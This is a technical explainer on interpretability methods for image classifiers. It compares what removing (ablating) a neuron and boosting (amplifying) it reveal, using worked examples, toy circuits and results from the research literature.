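# Do neurons that matter when removed also matter when boosted? Ablation and amplification tests in image classifiers

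## What do the two tests ask about a neuron?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, such as "zebra", "horse" or "ski resort". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose settings, called weights, come from training on large numbers of pictures. The individual elements of a network are its neurons, or units. Nobody assigns them roles by hand, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each one contributes. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025), a survey of this field, known as mechanistic interpretability, divides the field's methods into observation, which leaves the network as it is, and intervention, which changes something inside the network and records the effect.

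Ablation removes a neuron's activity, and amplification raises it. A neuron can appear important in one test but not in the other, so the two results are not interchangeable measures of its importance.

### From pixels to a predicted class

A photo of a zebra enters a convolutional neural network (CNN) as a grid of numbers, three per pixel. The first layer holds a set of filters, each a small block of weights. The network slides each filter across the image, multiplies its weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. This produces a new grid with high numbers wherever the local pattern matches the filter. ReLU then turns negative numbers into zero, and pooling layers shrink the grids, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each small block. *CNN Explainer* (2020), an interactive teaching tool, displays this arithmetic layer by layer. The next layer's filters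 take all of these grids as input, so they can match more complicated patterns. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) describes a progression from edges in early layers through textures to whole objects at the end.

Here, a "unit" is a whole channel, which consists of one filter and its output grid. The unit's activation is the grid of numbers it outputs for a given image. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, also treat the filter as the basic unit. They studied VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers, the last of which has 512 units.

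After the convolutional layers, VGG-16 has three layers without sliding filters, and the last one outputs a score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. With only three classes and logits of 9 for zebra, 7 for horse and 5 for tiger, the probabilities are 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. The network predicts the class with the highest logit.

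A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. It then passes the lists through a series of layers, mostly without using sliding filters. In each layer, the patches exchange information, and then a small network processes each list separately. A unit is usually one hidden element of that small network and has one activation per patch. CLIP, a model from OpenAI, pairs an image encoder, which may be a CNN or a transformer, with a text encoder. Its training pulls the vectors of matching pictures and captions together. To classify a photo, the user writes a caption for each class ("a photo of a zebra"), and CLIP chooses the class whose caption vector is closest to the image's vector. The similarity scores serve as logits, so both tests still apply.

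### Removing and boosting a "stripes" channel

Suppose a late layer of the CNN contains a channel that has high values wherever the picture shows stripes and feeds the zebra logit. Researchers have looked for stripes inside real networks. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) uses stripes as an example of a concept that an analyst can locate in a layer, though as a direction across many units rather than as a single unit. In *Best of both worlds* (2021), the classifier's zebra predictions appeared to depend mostly on the presence of an animal and on stripes, and partly on grassy backgrounds.

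To ablate the channel, the experimenter runs the network on the photo up to the channel's layer, replaces the channel's grid with zeros (or another uninformative value, such as its average over many photos), and then runs the remaining layers. Bau and colleagues removed units by setting their output to zero without retraining the network. To amplify the channel, the experimenter intervenes at the same point but multiplies the grid, adds something to it, or fixes it at a high value. Neither test changes the network's weights.

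Multiplication puts the two tests on one scale. Let λ, the scale factor, be the number that multiplies the channel's activation. At λ = 0 the channel is gone, at λ = 1 nothing has changed, and at λ = 2 the activation has doubled. Let g(λ) be whatever output the experimenter has chosen to watch, here the zebra logit. Plotted against λ, it gives the response curve. The two effects are then differences between points on that curve:

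A = g(1) − g(0), the ablation effect: what the output loses when the channel goes.

B = g(2) − g(1), the amplification effect: what the output gains when the channel doubles.

A positive value means the channel supports the class, and a negative value means it works against the class. For example, if the zebra logit is 6.5 without the channel, 9 normally and 10 with the channel doubled, then A = 2.5 and B = 1.

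The result depends heavily on which output the experimenter measures. If the horse and tiger logits stay at 7 and 5, ablation cuts the zebra probability from about 87% to about 35%, and the prediction switches to horse. Doubling raises the probability to about 95%, but the prediction was already zebra, so it doesn't change. An experimenter who counts only changed predictions would record an effect for ablation and none for amplification, although the zebra logit changed both times.

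### A strong response does not prove use

If the stripes channel is ten times more active on zebras than on any other animal, an outside observer can use its activations to detect zebras. The classifier may still not rely on the channel to recognize them. The weights from the channel to the zebra logit could be close to zero, the channel could mainly serve another class, such as pedestrian crossings, or a second pathway could cancel its contribution.

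A unit that activates on trees might have a causal role in the network or might only correlate with trees, as Bau and colleagues point out. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) explains this problem using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions. The lowest rung is whether two things go together, and the next is whether changing one changes the other. Evidence from a lower rung does not justify a claim on a higher one. The paper is about language models, but the point holds for any network. A high activation on zebras is evidence from the lowest rung, while ablation and amplification both belong to the second.

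*Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion* (Morcos and Barrett, 2018) describes experiments that deleted neurons from image classifiers and measured how much accuracy fell. "Cat neurons", active only for pictures of cats, were no more important than neurons with no obvious preference. That result concerns accuracy over all classes together, which would barely change if a deleted unit mattered only for recognizing zebras. Barrett and colleagues report that selectivity is related to the largest drop in any single class, but only weakly, with a correlation of about 0.22 in magnitude. Some highly selective units were critical for one class, but many did not matter.

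### Necessity and sufficiency

A unit is necessary for an output if the output fails without it, and sufficient if activating it produces the output. Ablation only loosely tests necessity, and amplification only loosely tests sufficiency, but some researchers use these terms for the two tests. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) reports zeroing filters in a small CNN under "necessity" and amplifying them by factors of 30 to 70 under "sufficiency".

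Ablation measures how much the network needs a channel while everything else is still in place. If two channels detect stripes, zeroing one may barely change the zebra logit, even though that channel would be indispensable if the other were missing. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain such cases with logic gates. Their experiments copy activations from one run of a language model into another, but the same reasoning applies to image classifiers. If the zebra logit rises when either of two stripe channels is active (an OR gate), removing one channel does nothing, but switching one on in a picture without stripes is enough to raise the logit. If the logit rises only when a stripes channel and a horse-shape channel are active together (an AND gate), removing either one breaks the prediction, but switching on the stripes channel for a picture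 of a plain curtain does nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda conclude that a component can be necessary to maintain a behaviour without being sufficient to restore it, and vice versa. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), also on language models, treats even a removal that changes the answer as proof only that one intervention works, not as a description of the mechanism.

Amplification measures how much a unit influences the output when its activity is increased from its current level, with the rest of the network still running. In the zebra photo, where the legs, the mane and the savannah are also present, doubling the stripes channel shows how much further the zebra logit moves. It doesn't show whether stripes alone would have produced "zebra". A small change could mean that the channel has little influence, or that the later layers already had all the stripe signal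 they can use. If the channel's activity is zero, as it might be on a photo of a brown horse, doubling it changes nothing, so B is zero however strongly the channel connects to the zebra logit.

To find out whether some units suffice without the others, researchers use a different experiment, the preservation test. They keep the chosen units, remove the rest of the layer and see whether the behaviour survives. Bau and colleagues did this with a version of VGG-16 that classifies scenes. The intact network told ski resorts from all other scenes with 81.4% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Without the four most important units of the last convolutional layer, which detect snow, mountains, houses and trees, it scored 64.0%, and without the top 20 it scored 53.5%. With those 20 kept and the other 492 removed, it still reached 77.7%. So the 20 units nearly suffice for this one distinction, at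 least while every other layer stays intact. They do not suffice for the network's whole task, since accuracy over all 365 scene classes fell from 53.3% to 2.1%. Bau and colleagues did not amplify any units. The language-model study *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) likewise tests sufficiency by keeping only the chosen neurons, and necessity by removing them.

Neuroscientists paired these two kinds of test long before anyone applied them to classifiers. Inactivating a brain region, for example through a lesion, can establish that a perception needs it, and stimulating the region can establish that its activity suffices (Rauschecker, Dastjerdi and colleagues, 2011, *Illusions of Visual Motion Elicited by Electrical Stimulation of Human MT Complex*). Strokes around the brain's motion area have left a few patients unable to see movement. When Rauschecker and colleagues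 passed current through that area in two patients with implanted electrodes, the patients saw illusory motion in 24 of 26 trials. Fetsch, Odean and colleagues (2018), in *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*, used light to suppress neurons tuned to one direction in monkeys that judged which way a cloud of dots was drifting. The monkeys' choices shifted away from that direction, whereas electrical stimulation had shifted them towards it. The effect of suppression weakened within tens of minutes, apparently because the brain compensated. Too strong a current can hide the effect of stimulation. In an earlier monkey experiment described by Cicmil and Krug (2015) in *Playing the electric light orchestra*, 10 microamperes biased choices in the expected direction, but 80 microamperes abolished the bias and made performance worse overall. Different brain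 systems may also be able to produce the same behaviour, which *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* calls degeneracy, and then no single area is both necessary and sufficient. A classifier with fixed weights cannot relearn between trials, so it cannot compensate in the way the monkeys' brains apparently did. Backup pathways and excessive stimulation can still complicate tests of both brains and classifiers.

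### Why anyone wants both results

Someone who wants to explain a decision needs the ablation effect, which measures how much of the score the network gave would disappear without a unit, such as the stripes channel in the case of the zebra logit. Someone who wants to edit a model also needs to know what happens when they amplify a unit. Chouman and colleagues imagine a practitioner who wants to find the "dog" filters in a CNN and learn what amplifying them would do. Bau and colleagues switched units both on and off in a network that generates images, where activating 20 "door" units added doors to buildings but not to trees or the sky. In their classifier, they only removed units.

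Running both tests is most clearly useful when looking for faults. Suppose that the zebra classifier also has a channel for savannah grass. Ablating it on zebra photos shows how much correct answers depend on the background. Amplifying it on photos of cows in a field shows whether extra grass signal can make the classifier label a cow as a zebra. Ablation could have little effect, because the stripes are enough to identify the zebra, while amplification reveals a weakness. Adversarial attacks, small changes to an image that make a classifier answer wrongly, can exploit weaknesses of this kind. Bau and colleagues analysed them as attacks on the units that matter most to a class. In principle, an attacker can lower the activations of units that support the right answer or raise those of units that support a wrong one, and ablation alone tests only the first route.

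## When should the two tests agree, and when must they differ?

The ablation effect A and the amplification effect B are neighbouring steps along the same response curve, from λ = 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2. If the curve is a straight line, g(λ) = c + sλ, then both steps equal the slope s, so the tests must agree. If it bends, they usually differ, and the difference measures the bend:

B − A = g(2) − 2g(1) + g(0)

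Mathematicians call the right-hand side a second difference. It is positive when the curve gets steeper and negative when the curve flattens. In the earlier zebra example, A was 2.5 and B was 1, so B − A = −1.5 and the curve flattens. Most of the channel's effect comes before its activation reaches the normal level.

So A and B can differ even when both tests are accurate, because the curve they measure may not be straight. A = B doesn't prove that the curve is straight either, because three points can lie on a line even if the curve between them doesn't. Suppose a logit jumps by 2 at both λ = 0.5 and λ = 1.5 and is flat everywhere else. Then A = B = 2, although a 10% boost would do nothing. Measuring g at a few more values of λ would show that the curve isn't straight.

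### The slope at normal activity

Any smooth curve looks straight from close up. Approximating g around λ = 1 with a Taylor expansion gives

A ≈ g′(1) − ½g″(1)

B ≈ g′(1) + ½g″(1)

where g′(1) is the slope at normal activity and g″(1) is the rate at which the slope is changing there. The slope enters both effects in the same way, while the curvature pushes them apart. To first order, meaning without the curvature term, A and B are the same number.

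g′(1) is the sum, over every value in the unit's grid, of the activation multiplied by its gradient, which is how fast the output changes as that activation rises. This sum is usually called "activation times gradient". One backward pass through the network computes it for every unit, whereas ablation needs a separate run for each.

Researchers mostly use this quantity to predict the effect of removal. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes the version for inputs as a first-order estimate of the effect of setting an input to zero, and *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) gives the same formula for masking one activation inside a CNN. By the derivation above, it equally estimates the effect of doubling the activation.

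Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019), in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, checked the estimate against real removals. They multiplied each channel by a "gate" fixed at 1, which is the same as λ, and computed how steeply the loss (the error that training minimizes) depended on each gate. Then they set filters to zero one at a time and measured the change in loss. In ResNet-101, a deep CNN, the estimated and measured rankings of filters had a correlation of 0.965. In the smaller ResNet-18, the slope alone already ranked the filters well, with a correlation of 0.924, and including the curvature term raised it to 0.957.

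The high rank correlation that Molchanov and colleagues found is weaker support for A ≈ B than it looks. Their method scores filters by squared changes in the loss, which discards the sign. A high rank correlation requires only that removing filters with steeper slopes tends to change the loss more, so the response curves could still bend. They also never doubled a gate.

The estimate, activation times gradient, can be badly wrong near a kink. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) discusses a ReLU that stays at zero until its input x passes 10 and then outputs x − 10. At x = 10.1 the output is 0.1, but the estimate is 10.1. Removing the input lowers the output by 0.1, and doubling it raises the output by 10.1, so the estimate is about a hundred times too large for removal (A) and exactly right for doubling (B). *Axiomatic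 Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the opposite case, a function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. For an input on the flat part, the gradient is zero, so the estimate is too. Doubling the input doesn't change the output, but removing it lowers the output from 1 to 0.

### Agreement by construction in the last layer

Many CNNs end in the same way. Global average pooling replaces each channel's grid with its average, and a single linear layer turns the averages into logits. *Model Guidance via Explanations Turns Image Classifiers into Segmentation Models* (2024) treats this as the standard design. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, used it to show which parts of an image support a class, since the logit is then just a weighted sum of the pooled channels. If F is a channel's pooled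 activation and w is its weight to the class, multiplying the channel by λ changes one term of that sum:

g(λ) = (all other terms) + λwF

A = B = wF

When pooled channels feed directly into a linear output layer, removing a channel and doubling it change each logit by equal and opposite amounts on every image. If the stripes channel has a pooled activation of 0.8 and a weight of 2.5 to zebra, removing it lowers the zebra logit by 2 and doubling it raises the logit by 2. If its weight to horse is −0.5, removing it raises the horse logit by 0.4 and doubling it lowers the logit by 0.4. *Grad-CAM* (2016) shows that in such a network, the gradient of a class score with respect to a pooled channel is the channel's weight, so a first-order estimate of either effect is exact.

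The same equality would hold in an untrained network with random weights. A plot of A against B for the last channels of such a classifier will be a perfect diagonal, which confirms that the code works but gives no evidence about mechanism. A is still worth knowing because it is the channel's actual contribution to the logit on that image, but B adds no further information.

The guarantee has limits:

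- The experimenter has to scale the grid that goes into the pooling. In a ResNet, the output of the last convolution first joins a skip connection (a copy of earlier activations that bypasses some layers) and passes through a ReLU, so scaling it before that point can bend the curve.
- Intermediate layers remove the guarantee. VGG-16, the network that Bau and colleagues studied, has two layers with ReLUs between its last convolutional layer and its logits.
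- Both steps must have the same size. Suppose the experimenter replaces the stripes channel with its average over many photos, say 0.3, instead of zero. Removal now costs 2.5 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 1.25, while doubling still adds 2, even though the response is perfectly linear.

Replacing average pooling with max pooling over the whole grid makes no difference, because doubling every value in a grid also doubles the largest one.

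### Five toy circuits

Small made-up circuits show what can happen with units further from the output. In each circuit, units a and b both have an activation of 1, and the experimenter scales only a.

| Circuit | Output | g(0) | g(1) | g(2) | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | λa + b | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Backup | max(λa, b) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Joint requirement | min(λa, b) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
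| Threshold | ReLU(λa − 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Capped sum | min(λa + b, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

These are simple functions. A network can build each of the four bent ones with a single ReLU. For example, max(a, b) is b + ReLU(a − b), and min(a, b) is a − ReLU(a − b).

In the backup circuit, removing a has no effect because b compensates, but doubling a raises the output because b can't offset the increase. In the joint requirement, a is necessary, but increasing it has no effect unless b also increases. The threshold circuit gives the same two results as the backup circuit, although it has no backup, because a is too weak at its normal level to affect the output. A and B alone can't separate these two explanations, but removing b as well can, because a then becomes essential in the backup circuit while nothing changes in the threshold circuit.

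The capped sum is the most awkward case because both tests show no effect. Removing a doesn't change the output, since b alone reaches the cap, and doubling a can't push the output past it. Yet removing both units lowers the output from 1 to 0. Shrikumar and colleagues use this circuit to show that removing one input at a time can miss inputs that matter. Activation times gradient also misses them, because the gradient there is zero. A unit can therefore matter even when A = B = 0.

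If units can only be on or off, the capped sum is an OR gate, and removing one unit at a time can't fully reveal an OR gate. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, therefore combine removal with restoration, which switches components back on in a run where the others are missing. Together, the two methods find every member of AND gates, OR gates and plain sums. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026), also about language models, recommends the same combination.

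Amplification does not complement ablation the way restoration does. In the capped sum, restoring unit a when both units are off raises the output from 0 to 1, but doubling it when both are on leaves the output at 1. An experimenter who pairs removal with doubling can therefore still miss an OR gate.

The results also depend on the image, because the activations do. In the joint requirement, if b is 3 instead of 1, scaling a gives outputs of 0, 1 and 2, and the tests agree. In the backup circuit, if a is only 0.4, scaling it gives outputs of 1, 1 and 1, and both effects disappear. Averaging over images can hide these differences. If a unit has A = 1 and B = 0 on one photo and A = 0 and B = 1 on another, both averages are 0.5, and the unit appears to respond linearly.

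When a = 0, as with the dormant stripes channel on the brown-horse photo, every row of the table becomes flat and activation times gradient is zero. The two tests appear to agree perfectly, but only because neither has changed anything. To find out what the channel can do, the experimenter has to add activity to it or fix it at a positive value.

### Adding up effects along a path

The slope at λ = 1 can mislead, but integrating the slope gives the exact effects. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, A is the integral of g′(λ) from 0 to 1, and B is the integral from 1 to 2. Integrated gradients, a method by Sundararajan and colleagues, relies on the same theorem. It starts from a baseline, such as a black image, moves in a straight line to the real image, and adds up each pixel's gradients on the way. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) explains that this helps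 when the output is flat around the real image, because the sum also includes the parts of the path where the output was still changing. The pixels' scores always add up to the difference between the output for the real image and the output for the baseline, a property called completeness.

If only one unit moves, from zero to its actual activation, this sum is exactly A. But integrated gradients moves all the inputs together, which changes how much credit each one gets. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂) with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while an older method from economics gives each input half. The researchers consider the choice between the methods somewhat subjective. Ablation treats the two inputs alike, because removing either one reduces the output to 0. But doubling x₁ raises the output from 1 to 2, while doubling x₂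 doesn't change it.

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extended the idea to units inside the network. They call their measure conductance. As the image moves from the baseline (α = 0) to its final form (α = 1), a unit's activation y changes, and this change affects the output F. Conductance adds up the part of the output's change that passes through the unit:

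conductance = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y)(dy/dα) dα

Suppose a and b rise together from 0 to 1 in the capped sum. The output reaches its cap when each is at 0.5 and stays there, so each unit has a conductance of 0.5. Conductance therefore detects two units that ablation and doubling miss. The conductances in a layer also satisfy completeness, meaning that they add up to the total change in the output. Ablation effects do not. They sum to 0 in the capped sum and 2 in the joint requirement, although the output is 1 in both circuits. The backup circuit is a problem for path methods because the gradients of a maximum are undefined all along the path when its two inputs rise in step, as *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out.

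Dhamdhere and colleagues compared these measures with real removals in an Inception network, a CNN trained on the ImageNet photo collection. On 100 images, they removed each measure's ten top-ranked filters one at a time and recorded the drop in the predicted class's logit. Activation times gradient correlated with the drop at 0.92, conductance at 0.79, and activation alone at only 0.07. They regard the high score of activation times gradient as partly an artefact, because removing one filter at a time is close to computing a gradient. The derivation above supports this view, since both quantities describe a change to one unit while the rest of its layer stays fixed.

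In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) describe two ways to apply integrated gradients to hidden units. One moves the image from the baseline, as conductance does, and the other moves a whole layer's activations. Both change the unit and its neighbours together, so neither necessarily reproduces A. Both also stop at the actual activation, which matters more for a comparison with amplification. A path from 0 to 1 provides no evidence about what happens between 1 and 2, so a high conductance can't replace a boosting test.

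Other methods measure curvature directly. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists Integrated Hessians as a path method that includes second-order effects and divides the output among pairs of features. B − A is much cruder because it gives one number for the curvature along a single unit's scale and doesn't identify the other units involved.

### The choice of output can create a disagreement

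Even when a unit's effect on the logits is linear, the two tests can disagree because of what the experimenter measures. Suppose a classifier has two classes, zebra and horse, and on some photo the zebra logit exceeds the horse logit by 3. The stripes channel contributes 2 of those 3 points.

| Output | Removed | Normal | Doubled | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit margin | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
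| Zebra probability | 0.731 | 0.953 | 0.993 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Log of the probability | −0.313 | −0.049 | −0.007 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| Correct prediction (1 = yes) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The channel is the same in every row. It appears more than five times as important in the ablation test as in the amplification test when measured by probability, but only because a probability of 0.953 has little room to rise. It appears not to matter when measured by correct predictions. Heimersheim and Nanda warn of a similar problem in language models, where adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

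The asymmetry reverses when zebra is behind. If it trails by 3 points and the channel again supplies 2 points in its favour, removing the channel lowers the zebra probability by 4 percentage points, while doubling it raises the probability by 22. If the two classes are level, each change is 38 percentage points. A study that tests amplification on photos the classifier already gets right will therefore tend to find smaller effects on probability than one that uses photos the classifier is uncertain about, even if the units are identical.

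Accuracy over many photos also can rise only to 100%. If the classifier recognizes 98% of zebras, removing a neuron could lower accuracy on zebras by up to 98 percentage points, while doubling the neuron's output could raise it by at most 2.

When the tests measure the loss, their results can even have opposite signs. Scaling a unit has the same effect as scaling all the weights that lead out of it, and training has already adjusted those weights to make the average loss small. At the end of successful training, the average loss on the training images should therefore be nearly flat around λ = 1, and it may rise in both directions. If it does, and g is the negative of the loss, then g has a peak at λ = 1, so A is positive and B is negative. A unit that the network needs would seem harmful when doubled because its strength was already about right. Molchanov and colleagues also use the fact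 that average gradients shrink towards zero as training converges, which lets them read their importance score as the variance of the gradient across batches of images.

Heimersheim and Nanda trust the difference between two logits most. It doesn't saturate, and raising both logits equally doesn't change it. But the difference can also grow because the wrong class's logit has fallen, so they advise checking each logit separately.

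### What each kind of layer does to the curve

Curvature that remains in the logits comes from the layers between the unit and the output. Convolutions and other linear layers add none, and a ReLU adds some only when it switches on or off. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) notes that a ReLU network behaves linearly as long as no ReLU switches. If no later ReLU switches between λ = 0 and λ = 2, and no max pooling layer changes which value it keeps, A must equal B.

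If some do switch, the response is a series of straight segments joined at kinks. Each kink adds to B − A the change in slope at that point, multiplied by 1 minus the kink's distance from λ = 1. A kink at λ = 1 therefore adds its full change in slope, as in the backup, joint-requirement and threshold circuits, while a kink near 0 or 2 adds almost nothing. Kinks that steepen the curve can cancel kinks that flatten it.

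A unit in an early layer has many ReLUs after it, so its curve probably has many more kinks than that of a late unit. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, proved that in a randomly initialized network, the average number of straight pieces between kinks along a line through input space grows in proportion to the number of neurons. In small networks that classify handwritten digits, they counted roughly one piece per neuron before training, and training didn't change this much. Their lines changed the whole image, while λ changes one unit, so the count doesn't carry over directly.

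Batch normalization, common in CNNs, rescales each channel using its mean and spread. The network computes these from the current batch of images during training and keeps them fixed during inference, when it classifies new images. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) point out in *Batch Normalization* that the operation is then a linear transform of each activation. It multiplies by a constant and adds an offset, so it introduces no nonlinearity by itself.

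However, the offset makes the result depend on whether the channel is scaled before or after the normalization. Suppose the normalization subtracts 2 from a channel and a ReLU follows. A raw activation of 3 becomes 1. Scaling the raw value to 0, 3 and 6 gives −2, 1 and 4 after the subtraction, and 0, 1 and 4 after the ReLU, so A = 1 and B = 3. Scaling the channel after the normalization gives 0, 1 and 2, so A = B = 1. If the offset is positive, zeroing the channel before the normalization doesn't silence it. In ResNet-18, Molchanov and colleagues found that moving the gate from after a batch normalization layer to before it cut the correlation between their estimates and real removals from 0.924 to 0.295. The network also has to be in inference mode. In training mode, doubling a channel before batch normalization does almost nothing, because its mean and spread double too and the division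 cancels the change.

Layer normalization, the usual choice in vision transformers, instead computes the mean and spread across the neurons of a single sample, including at inference, as *Delving into the Estimation Shift of Batch Normalization in a Network* (2022) explains. Changing one value therefore changes the normalized values of the others. Suppose a layer has the values 2, 1, −1 and −2. The first value normalizes to 1.26. Removing it lowers that to 0.45, and doubling it raises it to 1.53, so A = 0.82 and B = 0.26. The second value stays at 1 before normalization, but its normalized value falls from 1.34 to 0.63 to 0.22 as the first rises from 0 to 2 to 4. Boosting a unit through layer normalization thus has diminishing returns and also weakens the signals of other units. Because a standard vision transformer applies layer normalization just before its output layer, A = B is not guaranteed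 to hold exactly even for units in the last block. CLIP adds another normalization step when it scales the image's vector to a fixed length before comparing it with the captions.

Attention, the mechanism through which a transformer's patches exchange information, can also make the response to scaling a unit nonlinear. Each patch takes a weighted average of information from all patches, and a softmax over matching scores sets the weights. If a unit changes only the information that a patch passes on, the effect is linear. If it changes the scores, the softmax produces the same S-shaped response as in the probability example. With two patches and a score margin of 3, of which the unit supplies 2, the weight on the favoured patch is 0.731 with the unit removed, 0.953 with it unchanged and 0.993 with it doubled. If the unit affects both sides of a match, the score can contain a term in λ². The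 small networks between the attention layers often replace ReLUs with smooth functions, which curve gradually instead of having a sharp kink.

Skip connections limit these effects because they carry a running total past each layer, and the layer only adds to it. In ViT-B, a vision transformer, Melander and colleagues found that removing a whole attention layer, or the whole small network in one block, lowered performance by only about 10%. A single hidden element is one of 3,072 in its layer, so in most cases it probably changes the running total very little. The response to such small changes is nearly linear, so A and B should be nearly equal, and both should be close to zero. Larger disagreements are more likely for the few units with strong effects, or when an experimenter scales many units at once.

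## How is a removal test built, and what has it found?

Two experimenters can remove the same channel from the same classifier and report different effects, depending on what they put in its place, how many units they remove together, which output they record and whether they retrain the network afterwards. These choices explain much of a long dispute about whether units that respond mainly to one class matter to a classifier.

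### What to put in the unit's place

The ablation effect A compares the intact unit with λ = 0, so it assumes zero ablation. After a ReLU, a channel outputs zero when its pattern is absent, so zero is a natural choice. But some units are active on every image, and the later layers never received a zero from them during training.

Mean ablation instead uses the unit's average activation over a set of images. Resample ablation uses the unit's activation on another, randomly chosen image. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose optimal ablation, which uses whichever constant does the least damage. They define damage as the rise in average loss, measured against the intact model's own predictions. To find the constant, they start at the mean and adjust it by gradient descent.

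Li and Janson separate two ways in which replacing a unit's value can do harm. Deletion removes the information the unit carried about this particular image, while spoofing adds false information. A removal test should measure only the harm from deletion. Spoofing occurs, for example, when a stripes channel gets its replacement value from a zebra photo and then signals stripes on a photo of a brown horse.

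Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation all delete everything the unit conveyed about the image, because none of the replacement values depends on that image. Any difference in damage between them must therefore come from spoofing, where the replacement value passes false information to the later layers. Optimal ablation uses the constant that does the least damage, so it can never do more damage than the others. The damage from resampling, for example, is an average over many constants, so it can't be lower than the damage from the best constant. Some spoofing may remain even with optimal ablation, since every possible value of a unit may carry some information to the later layers.

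The only measurements of this split come from GPT-2, a language model. For the median component, optimal ablation did 33% as much damage as mean ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 11% as much as zero ablation, so most of the damage the older methods measured there came from spoofing.

Image classifiers show a different pattern. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, removed growing numbers of channels from CNNs trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes. Replacing the channels with their means did significantly more damage than replacing them with zeros, probably because many channels output 0 on most images. If a channel outputs 10 on one photo in ten and 0 on the rest, its mean is 1, so mean ablation makes it output 1 on those too. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance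 Using Information Theory*, found that zeros did slightly more damage than means in a few of their networks.

In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024), Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama replaced the activations of a random half of the units in a vision transformer's attention layers. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 80.3% to 48.7% when they used either zeros or mean activations, and to 39.3% when they used activations copied from images of random pixels.

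The replacement value can also change which unit looks more important. Suppose half the test photos show zebras, and two channels feed the zebra logit, each with a weight of 1. A background channel always outputs 3, and a stripes channel outputs 2 on zebras and 0 on everything else.

| Channel | Output on zebras | Average over all photos | Drop in zebra logit on zebras, zero ablation | Drop in zebra logit on zebras, mean ablation |
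|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Stripes | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Zero ablation ranks the background channel first, while mean ablation ranks the stripes channel first. The background channel adds 3 points to the zebra logit on every photo, so it can't help tell zebras from other animals. Mean ablation measures only what varies between photos. Optimal ablation would give the same result as mean ablation here if the loss were the squared change in the zebra logit, because the mean is the constant that minimizes squared error. Only zero ablation reliably makes a change the same size as the doubling step.

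Some experimenters remove a unit by zeroing its incoming weights rather than its activation. If batch normalization follows, its offset can keep the channel active.

### How many units, which output, and whether to retrain

A layer of 512 channels allows 512 single removals, 130,816 pairs and more than 10³⁵ sets of 20. Nobody can test every set, so experimenters who remove groups need a rule for choosing them. They can remove units in random order, in order of some score, or greedily, at each step removing the unit whose loss does the most further damage. A cumulative ablation curve plots accuracy against the number of units removed.

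Overall accuracy changes little when removing a unit damages only one class. With 365 equally common classes, a 50-point drop in one class's accuracy lowers overall accuracy by only 0.14 points. Measuring each class separately reveals the effect, but the results are noisy. With 50 test photos per class, each changed prediction moves that class's accuracy by 2 points, and the largest of several hundred such noisy changes can look meaningful even if the unit has no special role. Measuring logits instead of accuracy avoids part of this problem.

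Retraining a network after removing a unit tests whether the network can learn to manage without that unit, rather than whether it was using it. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, deleted a quarter of the filters in either of the two most sensitive layers of VGG-19, a deeper relative of VGG-16, and then trained the damaged network further. A single pass through the training photos brought top-5 accuracy, the share of photos whose true class is among the network's five best guesses, back to within 1 percentage point of its original level. They then repeated the deletion and retraining until about 80% of a layer's filters were gone, and the remaining loss was still under 4 points. Someone who tested only the retrained network would conclude that those filters hardly mattered. A removal test should therefore be run without retraining if its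 results will be compared with a boosting test, so that both tests measure the same network.

### Do class-selective units matter?

Morcos and colleagues started the dispute in 2018. They scored each unit's class selectivity from its average activation on each class:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average over all other classes. A unit that averages 8 on zebras and 2 on everything else scores 0.6. A score of 0 means the unit responds equally to all classes, and 1 means it responds to only one.

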